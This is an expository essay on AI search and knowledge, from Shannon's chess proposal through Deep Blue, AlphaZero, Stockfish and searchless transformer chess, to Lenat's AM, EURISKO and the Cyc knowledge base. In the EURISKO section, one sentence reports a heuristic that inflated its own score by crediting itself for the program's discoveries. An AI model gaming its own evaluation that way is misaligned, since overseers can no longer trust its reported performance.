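In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a plan for a chess program. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) puts the number of legal moves in a typical position at about 30. One move by each side then gives around 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game can be played in about 10^120 ways. A machine that checked a million of these games per second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Storing the right move for every position wouldn't work either, since there are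 about 10^43 positions.

A program therefore has to stop partway through and estimate who is ahead. Shannon proposed an evaluation function that gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. If White is a rook ahead but has two more bad pawns than Black, the score is +4 before counting available moves.

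Shannon then described two kinds of search program. Type A looks at every move to a fixed depth. Type B looks only at plausible moves, and follows checks, captures and threats until the position settles. Shannon thought type A would be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side takes about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at a million evaluations a second. A type A program may also stop in the middle of an exchange. If it stops just after White's queen has taken Black's, it counts White as a queen ahead, even though Black is about to recapture.

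### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Both types choose a move by minimax. White wants the highest score and Black wants the lowest, so the program assumes that Black will always make the reply that is worst for White. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the evaluation function gives these scores:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies well |
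|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +8 | −7 |
| C | +5, −6, +3 | −6 |

White should play A. Move B could lead to +8, but only if Black blunders.

Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer by scoring six positions instead of nine. The program first scores all three replies to A and finds that White can be sure of +1. The first reply to B leads to −7. Black's other replies can't make B any better for White than that, so the program rejects B without scoring them. The first reply to C gives +5, so C could still be better than A, but the second gives −6, and the program rejects C without scoring the third.

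The number of positions alpha-beta can skip depends on the order in which it examines moves. A program that looks at B, then C, then A has to score all nine positions. If it starts with A and always tries Black's best reply first, it scores only five. The reduction is much greater in larger trees. With 30 moves in every position and three moves for each side, minimax scores 729 million positions, while alpha-beta with perfect ordering scores about 54,000. With perfect ordering, the same computer can look about twice as far ahead.

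Alpha-beta uses heuristics more safely than a type B program does. If it orders the moves badly, it takes longer but still finds the move that minimax would have found. A type B program that selects moves badly may never examine the right one. Shannon warned of this danger, noting that a move that seems to give a piece away is often very strong.

Most early programmers nevertheless preferred type B. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, Shannon didn't have alpha-beta, and type B remained popular until computers and search methods improved enough for type A to overtake it. The timeline in UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997) dates the change to 1973, when David Slate and Larry Atkin abandoned their overcomplicated program and returned to a type A search. Their new program, Chess 4.0, won that year's computer championship, and other programmers began to switch.

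Later engines (chess-playing programs) were again somewhat selective about what they searched. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes several rules that Stockfish, a free engine that has long been among the strongest, uses to limit its search. One is based on the assumption that making a move is better than passing. If a side would still be doing very well after giving its opponent a free turn, Stockfish doesn't search the position fully. The assumption fails in the rare positions where every legal move makes things worse, so Stockfish uses simple heuristics to decide when the rule is safe.

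### What masters see and remember

Shannon preferred type B partly because of how people play. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had shown positions to chess masters and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. In Shannon's example, a master considered 44 positions in total across 16 lines of play, the longest of which was four and a half moves deep.

De Groot also found that grandmasters chose better moves than good club players without searching much more. The difference seemed to lie in what they saw on the board, because masters could look at a position for a few seconds and then reconstruct it almost perfectly from memory.

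In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon tested whether masters simply have better memories. They showed boards for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner. When the positions came from real games and had about 25 pieces, the master put around 16 pieces back correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three remembered only a few, and the master did no better than the beginner. The master's advantage came from familiar arrangements, such as a castled king behind its pawns, which a master can remember as one thing instead of five or six. Simon estimated that a master knows tens of thousands of these patterns.

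Three people is a very small sample. Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments in 1996 and found that strong players do have a small advantage on random positions, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance. But the basic result has held up well. It fits the idea that masters search little because they recognise many patterns, although a memory test can't show how they choose their moves.

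Search may still be important for experts. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied a simpler game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They built a model that scores positions by their features and searches the most promising lines first, and fitted it to people's moves. According to the model, stronger players planned further ahead. Stronger players also remembered positions more accurately.

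Van Opheusden and colleagues inferred the depth from a model, but they also checked the model against players' response times and eye movements. Chess is far more complicated than the game they studied, and its experts may rely more on patterns, but the study gives good reason to doubt that experts simply replace search with recognition. Knowing which lines are worth following may let a person look further ahead.

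### Deep Blue

Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996, then won the 1997 rematch by 3½ to 2½. The 1997 machine used 480 chips designed for chess (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). When Feng-hsiung Hsu designed Deep Blue's predecessor, Deep Thought, one of his original goals was to see what would happen if an existing type of chess machine ran about a thousand times faster.

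The Deep Blue team's slides for Hot Chips, a conference on chip design, describe a supercomputer with 30 nodes and 16 chess chips on each. It examined an average of 200 million positions per second. Every chip had one circuit for generating moves, others for evaluating positions and another for controlling the alpha-beta search. Deep Blue therefore had specialised, built-in modules in the engineer's sense.

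These chips contained a good deal of human chess knowledge. The slides call chip speed "secondary" and set the goal of including every evaluation term from chess books, along with new terms for computers' known weaknesses. In their 2002 paper *Deep Blue*, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Hsu reported that the chip recognised roughly 8,000 patterns, each with its own value. The team set many of these values by hand, with help from grandmasters. Deep Blue also had a library of opening moves and databases of solved endgames.

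Campbell and colleagues reported that Deep Blue typically looked about 12 half-moves (moves by one side) ahead in three minutes, and much further along forcing lines. With 30 choices at every step, a plain minimax search of 12 half-moves would have taken about 84 years at 200 million positions per second. Alpha-beta pruning and good move ordering accounted for most of the time saved.

"Brute force" is therefore only half right for Deep Blue. It tried around 36 billion possibilities in three minutes, some 800 million times as many as de Groot's master. But unlike the British Museum algorithm, it also used a great deal of knowledge about which positions were good, and heuristics to decide which moves to try first and which lines to extend.

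Most of Deep Blue's knowledge was about judging positions. A master also has a strong sense of which few moves deserve attention, and Deep Blue made up for lacking this with speed. The AI researcher Rich Sutton later used this history to argue that computation tends to beat built-in human knowledge.

### AlphaZero

Twenty years after Kasparov's defeat, the AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero, a program with no human chess knowledge beyond the rules. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move, which is a guess about how good the move will turn out to be. It also gives the position a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win).

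These outputs guide Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, AlphaZero repeatedly follows a line of moves into the tree. At each step, it tends to choose moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good values so far, and that it hasn't tried often. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and AlphaZero adds the result to the averages for all the moves that led there. After many such runs, it plays the move it has tried most often. The move it favours can change during the search. In one game against Stockfish, it first favoured pushing a pawn to c6 but eventually played a different pawn to d5.

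At first the network's outputs are random. AlphaZero plays against itself, and gradient descent (repeatedly adjusting the network's connections to reduce its error) then trains the network on the games. Silver and colleagues give the error for each position as

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the final result of the game and v is the result the network predicted, so the first term grows as the prediction gets worse. π is the share of the search that went to each move and p is the probability the network gave it, so training on the second term moves the network's probabilities towards the search's shares. The last term penalises large connection strengths. As the network improves, so does the search that uses it, which then produces better moves for the network to learn from.

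AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training and finished training after nine. It then won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, according to Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It also won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and so examined about one position for every 10,000 of Stockfish's.

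AlphaZero searched much more selectively than Stockfish, looking at a thousandth as many positions. But running its large network once takes far more arithmetic than applying Stockfish's hand-made formula. AlphaZero also ran on four of Google's AI chips, which Stockfish couldn't use. The position counts therefore don't show which program was more efficient.

The counts also leave out training. AlphaZero trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or nearly 2.9 billion in all. The positions came from games generated on 5,000 AI chips, in which AlphaZero chose every move by search. Through this training, it had to learn by trial and error the equivalent of the human experience that Stockfish's programmers had put into its evaluation function.

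Even after all this learning, search during play still matters. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament that included AlphaZero with and without search. With 400 runs of the search per move, its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 2470. Without search, its rating was 1992 when it picked the move leading to the highest-valued position, and 1777 when it picked the move its network gave the highest probability. A 478-point lead means the version with search would score about 94% against the stronger version without it.

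### Stockfish learns to evaluate

A sufficiently fast neural network can also guide an alpha-beta search, although AlphaZero had seemed to show that a slow, selective search with a large network was better than a fast alpha-beta search. In August 2020 Stockfish adopted a small network of a kind first developed for shogi (Japanese chess). Most pieces stay where they are after a move, so the engine only has to update part of the calculation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network was trained on millions of positions that an engine had already scored with a moderately deep search.

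In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 Elo points. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, removed the hand-made evaluation entirely.

These improvements soon outweighed AlphaZero's lead. AlphaZero's score in the 1,000-game match put it about 52 Elo points above the 2016 Stockfish. Stockfish 14, released in 2021, was at least 400 points ahead of Stockfish 7, a top engine of 2016, a gain of about 80 points a year. The comparison is rough, because conditions differed and frequent draws make the gaps between top programs look smaller. AlphaZero never entered public tournaments, but Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same principles, did. Stockfish has repeatedly beaten Leela in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, most recently in 2025 with 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws.

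Stockfish still holds the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) title. It won its twelfth championship in a row in the season that ended in April 2026, beating the newer engine Reckless by 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, can search more than 500 million positions per second on the best hardware, and is stronger than any human even on old computers. Stockfish 19, released later that year, is up to 44 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 18.

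The two approaches have partly merged. The developers trained Stockfish 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong network from Leela, a program that follows AlphaZero's approach. The best engine therefore combines learned judgement, much of it from Leela, with even more search than Deep Blue used. Stockfish keeps getting stronger as its developers improve both its knowledge and its search, so its history is poor evidence that either makes the other unnecessary.

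### Grandmaster chess without search

To test how strong a program could be without looking ahead, Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to score every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models, to predict the scores. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

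The largest network had 270 million adjustable numbers. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles. It can't have memorised most of the answers, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2299, about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied the scores. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons. People tend to resign lost games, while programs play on and may avoid losing. Ratings from games against people and against programs may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do.

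The network has particular trouble finishing games it is winning. When several moves look certain to win, it may switch from one plan to another without delivering checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues got round this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99% and Stockfish agreed with those predictions. The rating of 2895 therefore reflects a little help from an engine that searches, but only in positions that were already won.

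The network might also do something like a search internally. Its layers process a position in sequence, so later layers could build on replies that earlier layers had worked out. When Ruoss and colleagues added layers while keeping the network's total size fixed, puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with two layers to 81.3% with sixteen, though four layers did worse than two and thirty-two did slightly worse than sixteen. This is only weak evidence of internal search, but in 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found more direct evidence in a Leela network. In some puzzles, its choice of move depended on internal information about the move it would play on its following turn.

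Networks can also identify features that searching engines miss, such as a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can never break through. An engine may search very far without detecting one, because nothing decisive happens and its evaluation still favours the side with more pieces. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, gives a position in which their network finds the only move that holds a fortress and correctly evaluates the game as drawn.

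The table compares these players, assuming the searching machines take three minutes per move. The human figure covers both de Groot's master and DeepMind's estimate in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) that a grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision.

| Player | Positions per move | Source of knowledge | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human master | Dozens to hundreds | Study and play | Far below today's engines |
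| Deep Blue, 1997 | About 36 billion | About 8,000 patterns chosen by people | Beat Kasparov 3½–2½ |
| AlphaZero, 2018 | About 11 million | Games against itself | Beat the 2016 Stockfish 155–6, with 839 draws |
| Network without search, 2024 | About 30, one for each legal move | Positions scored by Stockfish | Grandmaster level in fast games against people |
| Stockfish 18, 2026 | Up to about 90 billion | Positions scored by Leela | Stronger than any human |

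### Why chess programs were only good at chess

Shannon hoped that a chess program would "act as a wedge" for harder problems, including translating languages, orchestrating melodies and making military decisions. Deep Blue was little use for any of these because its chips could generate only chess moves and its 8,000 patterns did not apply outside the game.

Deep Blue's method didn't even work for every board game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on machine learning and games, nobody found good heuristics for Go, because the game is too subtle. Programs became strong at Go only when they learned to evaluate positions themselves.

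AlphaZero's method carried over to other games much better. The same algorithm, with almost the same settings, also beat the best programs at shogi and Go. But DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and a network trained on chess couldn't play Go. Silver and colleagues saw the result as a step towards more general systems, but acknowledged that AI systems often failed when a task changed even slightly.

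The method also depends on some unusual features of these games. The rules define every legal move and its effect, so a program can play millions of practice games inside a computer. Both players can see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear result to learn from. Shannon chose chess partly because its moves and goal were sharply defined. Translation has no short list of legal moves and no rule for deciding whether the translator has succeeded.

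## Cyc: searching millions of hand-written statements

Everyday language is harder for a program than chess, partly because it depends on facts that people rarely state. In the sentence "Somebody led a horse into a barn while its head was wet", we take "its" to refer to the horse. If we change "head" to "roof", we take "its" to refer to the barn. We can tell because we know that horses have heads and barns have roofs.

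In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down this kind of common sense by hand in a formal language that a computer could reason from. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the horse to explain how Cyc's staff decided what to write. The staff took random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader to fill something in.

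### Two discovery programs that ran out of ideas

Lenat's earlier programs relied on heuristics. His PhD project, finished in 1976, was AM (the Automated Mathematician), a program that looked for interesting concepts in mathematics. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics. It also kept a list of possible tasks, each with a score for how promising it looked, and always worked on the task with the highest score. Finishing a task could add new concepts and tasks.

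One heuristic made AM look for a looser version of any concept that had very few examples. Two sets are rarely equal, for instance, so AM loosened "equal" to "the same length", which is close to the idea of a number. It later reached prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.

Lenat watched AM's runs and helped it by giving names such as "prime numbers" to the concepts he recognised. He never published the code, and critics complained in 1984 that his thesis described many of the heuristics too vaguely for anyone to rebuild the program.

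After its early discoveries, AM moved on to trivial arithmetic and ran out of tasks worth doing. Lenat explained this with a rough count. Each discovery used about 24 heuristics, and each heuristic helped with about 24 discoveries, so the number of discoveries roughly equalled the number of heuristics. AM couldn't invent new heuristics, so the few hundred it had limited it to a few hundred discoveries.

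Its successor, EURISKO, could create and change its own heuristics. It became famous for winning a 1981 tournament of the game Traveller, in which players design a fleet of warships within a budget. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, while a typical opponent had about 20 large ones. Of the 96, 75 were slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small missiles. EURISKO won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules.

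Lenat ran EURISKO overnight and each morning removed the heuristics he thought were bad. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the Traveller win and EURISKO 40%. One heuristic reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

EURISKO also stalled, because its heuristics for finding heuristics stopped being productive after a dozen or so uses. Lenat concluded that both programs knew too little. He thought people avoid getting stuck because they can draw analogies from a huge store of everyday knowledge, as when a doctor thinks of treating an infection as surrounding an enemy. He also liked to describe how a medical expert system (a program that gives specialist advice using hand-written rules) diagnosed his rusty car with measles because it had reddish spots.

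A lack of knowledge isn't the only possible explanation for what happened to AM and EURISKO. Lenat noticed that small changes to the code for a mathematical function often produced another interesting function, while small changes to the code for a heuristic usually produced nonsense. EURISKO's new language was meant to fix this, but the program may still have lacked a good way to generate heuristics, however much knowledge it had.

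Lenat planned to write statements by hand until Cyc had enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. In 1985 he and his colleagues estimated that encoding 30,000 encyclopedia articles would take 150 person-years. They soon decided it would be more useful to encode what the encyclopedia's writers had assumed every reader already knew.

### CycL, default rules and contexts

Many knowledge bases (stores of formal statements that a program can draw conclusions from) hold only statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Casey works as an engineer". Cycorp, the company that took over the project in 1995, gives "Casey believes that Lara performed the patient examination" as an example that doesn't fit this pattern, because what Casey believes is itself a whole statement.

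Cyc's language, CycL, can express this because it allows statements about other statements. It also has variables and words for "every" and "some", so the statement that people love their children becomes

(∀x)(∀y) (is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)

which means that for every x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y.

Cyc treats nearly all of its statements as true by default, so it accepts each one unless something more specific overrides it. Teachers mostly sit down at work, gym teachers are an exception, and a gym teacher with a broken leg is an exception to the exception. Cyc can therefore find arguments on both sides of a question. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most people in the city of Vitoria speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc prefers the argument that he speaks Basque, because people in Vitoria are a narrower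 group than Spaniards.

Other statements are true only in a certain time, place or story. Cyc puts each statement in a context, also called a microtheory. A question about Jedi gets several names in the Star Wars context and none in the real-world context, and the two answers don't contradict each other. Contexts also inherit statements from more general ones, so the context for Canadian professional hockey includes Cyc's statements about hockey and about Canadian sports. About 10,000 contexts have names. When a new statement seems to contradict an old one, a software tool alerts the staff, who can often put the two in different contexts, such as different years.

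The staff tried to make every statement as general as they could. For example, they gave Cyc the biological classification and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. This saved them from writing a separate statement for every pair of living things, such as that no moose is a mouse. Ten thousand kinds of living thing make about 50 million pairs.

This saves a lot of writing, but Cyc then has to derive most of its answers. Lenat and Marcus estimate that a single step of reasoning from Cyc's statements could generate tens of billions of new conclusions, and that a few more steps could generate trillions of trillions. Almost all of these are useless for any given question, and it is hard to find the few that matter.

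### From a first step to a smile

Suppose a person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Lenat and Marcus answer this with six rules, all true by default:

- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- If you see an event, you know who did it and what they did.
- A person's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
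- When something makes you happy, you smile.

The situation also has to be in logical form. It contains a person p, a daughter d and an event e in which d walks. Person p sees e, and there is no earlier event in which d walks.

The program begins by assuming that p is not smiling, the opposite of what it has to prove. It then combines statements two at a time. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so p loves d. Since p sees the event, p knows that d is walking. There was no earlier walk, so this is d's first step, which is a significant accomplishment. So p has found out that a loved one has accomplished something significant, which makes p happy, and therefore p smiles. That contradicts the assumption, so the program rejects it and answers yes. The steps also serve as the explanation.

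Each rule has exceptions, so the answer is likely but not certain. If the six rules each held 95% of the time, independently, they would all hold about 74% of the time. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If those steps were independent and each 99% reliable, they would all hold only 37% of the time. The real figures may be much better, because many steps have no exceptions. Cyc doesn't calculate these probabilities. Its developers removed numerical certainties in the 1980s and had it compare the arguments for and against each answer instead.

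The example includes only the six rules that the argument needs, whereas the real Cyc has to pick them out from tens of millions of statements, which is the hard part.

### A birthday party and the absorption of photons

*Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey, 2016) describes how bad this problem gets in Cyc, which then held 21.7 million statements, about 365,000 concepts and 652,000 individual people, places and things.

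Like the Logic Theorist, Cyc mostly works backwards from the question, a method called backward chaining. It looks for a rule whose conclusion would answer the question, and then tries to prove the rule's conditions. Usually many rules lead to the same conclusion, so the search branches. If 50 rules applied at each step, there would be about 300 million possible five-step paths.

Many of these paths are absurd. Suppose somebody asks which smaller events make up a birthday party. Cyc has a physics rule that the chemical excitation of a thing is part of that thing's absorption of photons. Because the rule's conclusion, like the question, is about one event being part of another, the program applies the rule to the party and tries to prove that a birthday party is a kind of photon absorption.

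CycL restricts which terms can go where, but the restrictions don't help here because the rule requires only that the term be a kind of situation, and a birthday party is one. A question about what is inside a leaf cell can similarly lead to an irrelevant rule about cities and states.

Some rules also make the question harder each time the program uses them. Cyc had 99,238 rules of the form "if x is related to y, and y is related to z, then x is related to z". When the program works backwards from a question with one condition, such a rule turns it into a question with two, and the program has to find a y that satisfies both. In Sharma and colleagues' data, questions with one condition succeeded 94% of the time, and those with two or more less than 1%.

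Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur who knew Lenat, thinks Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem (*Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, 2023). Cyc's developers never found a fast general method for this search.

### Specialised reasoners in place of a general theorem prover

Any reasoning program has to trade the richness of its language against its speed. Many developers of similar systems chose a simpler language, but Lenat wanted to keep the full one, so he and his colleagues spent years looking for a single fast algorithm that could reason with it. Lenat and Marcus call that search a trap, because such an algorithm probably doesn't exist.

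The solution was to separate Cyc's knowledge from its reasoning methods. The staff write each statement once in CycL, without worrying about speed. Cyc can then store the same statement in several other forms, each suited to a specialised reasoner, a program that solves one kind of problem quickly. These reasoners are built-in modules in the engineer's sense. Cyc had 20 of them by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

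To answer the question "Is Austin in the Milky Way?", a general theorem prover might follow a chain of facts from Austin to Travis County, Texas, the United States, and so on through North America, the Earth and the solar system. At every step it would also have to deal with all the other rules about location. To show that Austin is not in France, it would have to try every chain and find that none led to France.

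"Is located in" is a transitive relation, which means that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. One of Cyc's reasoners works out all the consequences of such relations in advance and stores them. The chain from Austin to the Milky Way has eight places and seven links, and storing every pair takes 28 entries. The program can then check whether one of these places is in another by looking up one entry, and if the entry is missing, it doesn't have to search for a chain.

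The amount of storage is manageable because places are nested fairly neatly. A million places, each inside ten larger ones, would need ten million entries. But when a border moves, the program has to correct every entry that depended on the old border. Deep Blue's databases of solved endgames similarly took a lot of work in advance and almost none during the game.

The reasoner for transitive relations is fairly general, since it works for places, family trees and kinds of animal. Others are much narrower. One solves sets of linear equations, another recognises quadratic equations and applies the standard formula, and another balances chemical equations. So Cyc's reasoners mostly specialise in a form of problem, unlike the evolved programs that Cosmides and Tooby proposed, which specialise in subjects such as cheating or danger.

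When a question comes in, Cyc offers it to all the reasoners, and the most efficient one that can make progress goes first. Its result goes onto a shared blackboard, as in HEARSAY, and the process repeats on the rest of the problem. Reasoners have to estimate how long they will take. Cyc skips those that would take too long and interrupts those that run over.

At first Cyc had a general theorem prover as a last resort. Then the team noticed that it had timed out on more than a million questions in a row, over decades. Around 2013 they quietly turned it off. Lenat wrote that the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

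This was in effect an ablation, an experiment that disables part of a system to see which abilities suffer. It shows that the general prover added nothing within the time people were willing to wait. With the prover disabled, Cyc can miss a conclusion that follows from its own statements if none of the specialised reasoners reaches it. No program could avoid this completely, because no procedure can find every valid conclusion in a language as rich as CycL.

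Making Cyc faster also took human work. When Cyc was too slow for a new application, the team showed its chain of reasoning to people who did the job quickly and asked how they avoided all those steps. The team often turned the answer into a new reasoner, such as the one for chemical equations. So for many new kinds of problem, a person had to find the shortcut first, which is a serious limitation for a system meant to cope with unfamiliar problems.

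### The 2016 experiment: learning where to search

Even with more than 1,000 specialised reasoners, Cyc still had a lot of searching to do. Sharma and colleagues tested whether machine learning could guide the search better than Cyc's existing heuristics. Their two methods changed only the order in which Cyc explored its options.

Their first method learned where each rule tends to work. For a rule about the locations of things, they collected cases in which the rule had succeeded, such as the University of Minnesota being in Minneapolis, which is in Minnesota, and Angel Stadium being in Anaheim, which is in California. From 1,900 such cases, the program learned that the rule applies to things like buildings, in places with governments, within geographical regions. A leaf cell isn't a geographical region, so the program tries this rule late when a question is about a leaf cell. The patterns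 were decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests, and the experiment used 18,383 of them.

The other method estimated how many answers a question was likely to have. Sharma and colleagues ran many of Cyc's stored questions, sampled the smaller questions that came up along the way, and recorded 45 features of each, which gave them 2.5 million examples. The features included how deep the smaller question was in the search, how many unknowns it had and how many rules could apply to it. Some features were estimates of how much searching lay ahead, made by exploring one random path below the question.

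They then fitted a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It explained about 76% of the variation in the number of answers (on a logarithmic scale), and a version with only ten of the features did about as well.

To test the methods, Sharma and colleagues chose 3,748 questions that engineers had written for earlier projects or to test Cyc. They left out easy ones that needed no backward chaining. The questions were in three sets, one about the military, one about biology and one about everything else, including common sense. A typical biology question asked what causes the activity of a certain protein complex to fall during cell division. Each question had a five-minute time limit.

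| | Military | Biology | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 307 | 1,705 | 1,736 |
| Answered with existing heuristics | 48% | 64% | 26% |
| Answered with decision trees added | 57% | 94% | 81% |
| Answered with regression added | 85% | 94% | 86% |
| Answered with both added | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| Total time with existing heuristics | 13.7 hours | 55.0 hours | 100.8 hours |
| Total time with both added | 0.8 hours | 4.0 hours | 6.8 hours |

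Using both methods made Cyc about 14 times faster on average and raised the number of questions it answered from 1,690 to roughly 3,540. The knowledge base was the same each time, so the improvement came entirely from learned guidance. Cyc had previously failed to answer about half of the 3,540 questions because it searched the wrong parts of the knowledge base, which already held the statements it needed.

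AlphaZero's network guides its search in a similar way, though Cyc's learned parts were far simpler. Like good move ordering in alpha-beta search, the guidance only postpones unpromising paths. With a five-minute limit, however, Cyc may run out of time before trying some of them.

The training examples and test questions both came from Cyc's own collection, so the gain might be smaller on questions from outsiders. The percentages also measure how many questions Cyc answered, not how many it answered correctly. Still, the gain is surprisingly large for such simple methods, especially as Cyc's developers had been working on its reasoning for three decades.

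### What 2,000 person-years produced

Cyc grew roughly as its developers hoped, though much more slowly. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that 100 person-years of work had gone into about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written statements. Cycorp now says Cyc has more than 25 million statements, 1.5 million concepts and 40,000 kinds of relation. Lenat and Marcus put the total effort at 2,000 person-years, over 13 times the 1985 estimate for the encyclopedia articles.

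The most thorough independent assessment is Liu's *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary for the project. Liu counted 30 million rules at a cost of 200 million dollars, or about seven dollars per rule, and found no evidence of general intelligence. Around 1990, Lenat had predicted that Cyc would soon learn mainly by reading. In 2001 he expected it to match a typical person's knowledge by 2007. Neither prediction came true, and in 2023 people were still checking each statement by hand before it entered the system.

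There are no results for Cyc on public benchmarks either. Lenat often cited a test called the Winograd schema as proof that programs need common sense. The program has to work out who or what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known example, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. This is the same kind of puzzle as the wet horse. Cyc's developers had spent decades writing down the knowledge needed for it, but they never published a score on the test.

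Cyc may still reason well. In 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation, so outsiders could hardly tell what Cyc had achieved. But if Cyc had come close to general intelligence, Cycorp could easily have demonstrated it and had good reason to do so.

### Why Cyc fell short

One explanation is that logic is the wrong tool. A former summer employee wrote on Hacker News that Cyc's reasoning didn't feel human and that formal logic is a poor model of how people think. This is one person's impression, but some examples fit it. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it had melted. Bronze stays bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep its shape.

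Default rules and contexts can repair any particular mistake like this one, but somebody has to notice it first. CycL itself seems to be a real achievement. Marcus (2023), in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, quotes a researcher whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades and who considered Cyc the most expressive knowledge base. But being able to state almost any thought doesn't help much if the program can't work out the consequences in time.

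Lenat usually said that Cyc needed more knowledge, but his own forecasts count against this. Around 1990 he expected that once Cyc had about ten million facts, it would learn more easily by reading than from its staff. By 2016 it had more than twice that many statements. The 2016 experiment also shows that many failures came from poor search. It can't show how often knowledge was missing, because engineers had written the questions for Cyc and probably asked mostly about subjects it covered. The economist Robin Hanson has defended Lenat's view that an intelligent system needs an enormous amount of knowledge. That view could be right even if writing the knowledge out by hand was a bad way to supply it.

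Cyc's lack of eyes and hands can't be the main reason why it did so much worse than language models. Lenat and Marcus admit that some things are hard to put into words, such as what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener, but Lenat still thought that building robots was a distraction. Language models have since learned to discuss cats and can openers mainly from text.

Secrecy probably did some harm. Cycorp released a small part of Cyc for free in 2001, took most of its public documentation offline around 2015, and withdrew the free release in 2017, so outsiders had little chance to find mistakes or build better reasoners. But Cycorp's own staff had access to everything, and they couldn't get Cyc to learn by itself.

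The best explanation is that Cyc never learned to read well enough. To translate "the sheep is in the pen" into CycL, a program has to recognise that "pen" means an enclosure, since a writing pen is too small to hold a sheep. Lenat expected that once the staff had supplied enough of this kind of knowledge, Cyc could learn the rest by reading. In a 2006 test of automatic translation from English, only about half the statements produced were correct. Lenat and Marcus conceded in 2023 that Cyc's grasp of natural language was often not good enough, and proposed combining Cyc with a language model.

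Since Cyc couldn't read well, its staff had to supply nearly everything it gained, including the statements, the contexts and the specialised reasoners. The decision trees and the regression were an exception, and they improved Cyc's performance enormously for relatively little work. But they learned only how to search among statements that people had already written.

### Cyc as a business

Cyc has had paying customers for decades, including government agencies, banks and drug companies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, to find patients for medical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation on the sac around the heart), and the system was supposed to find matching patients and explain why it had chosen them.

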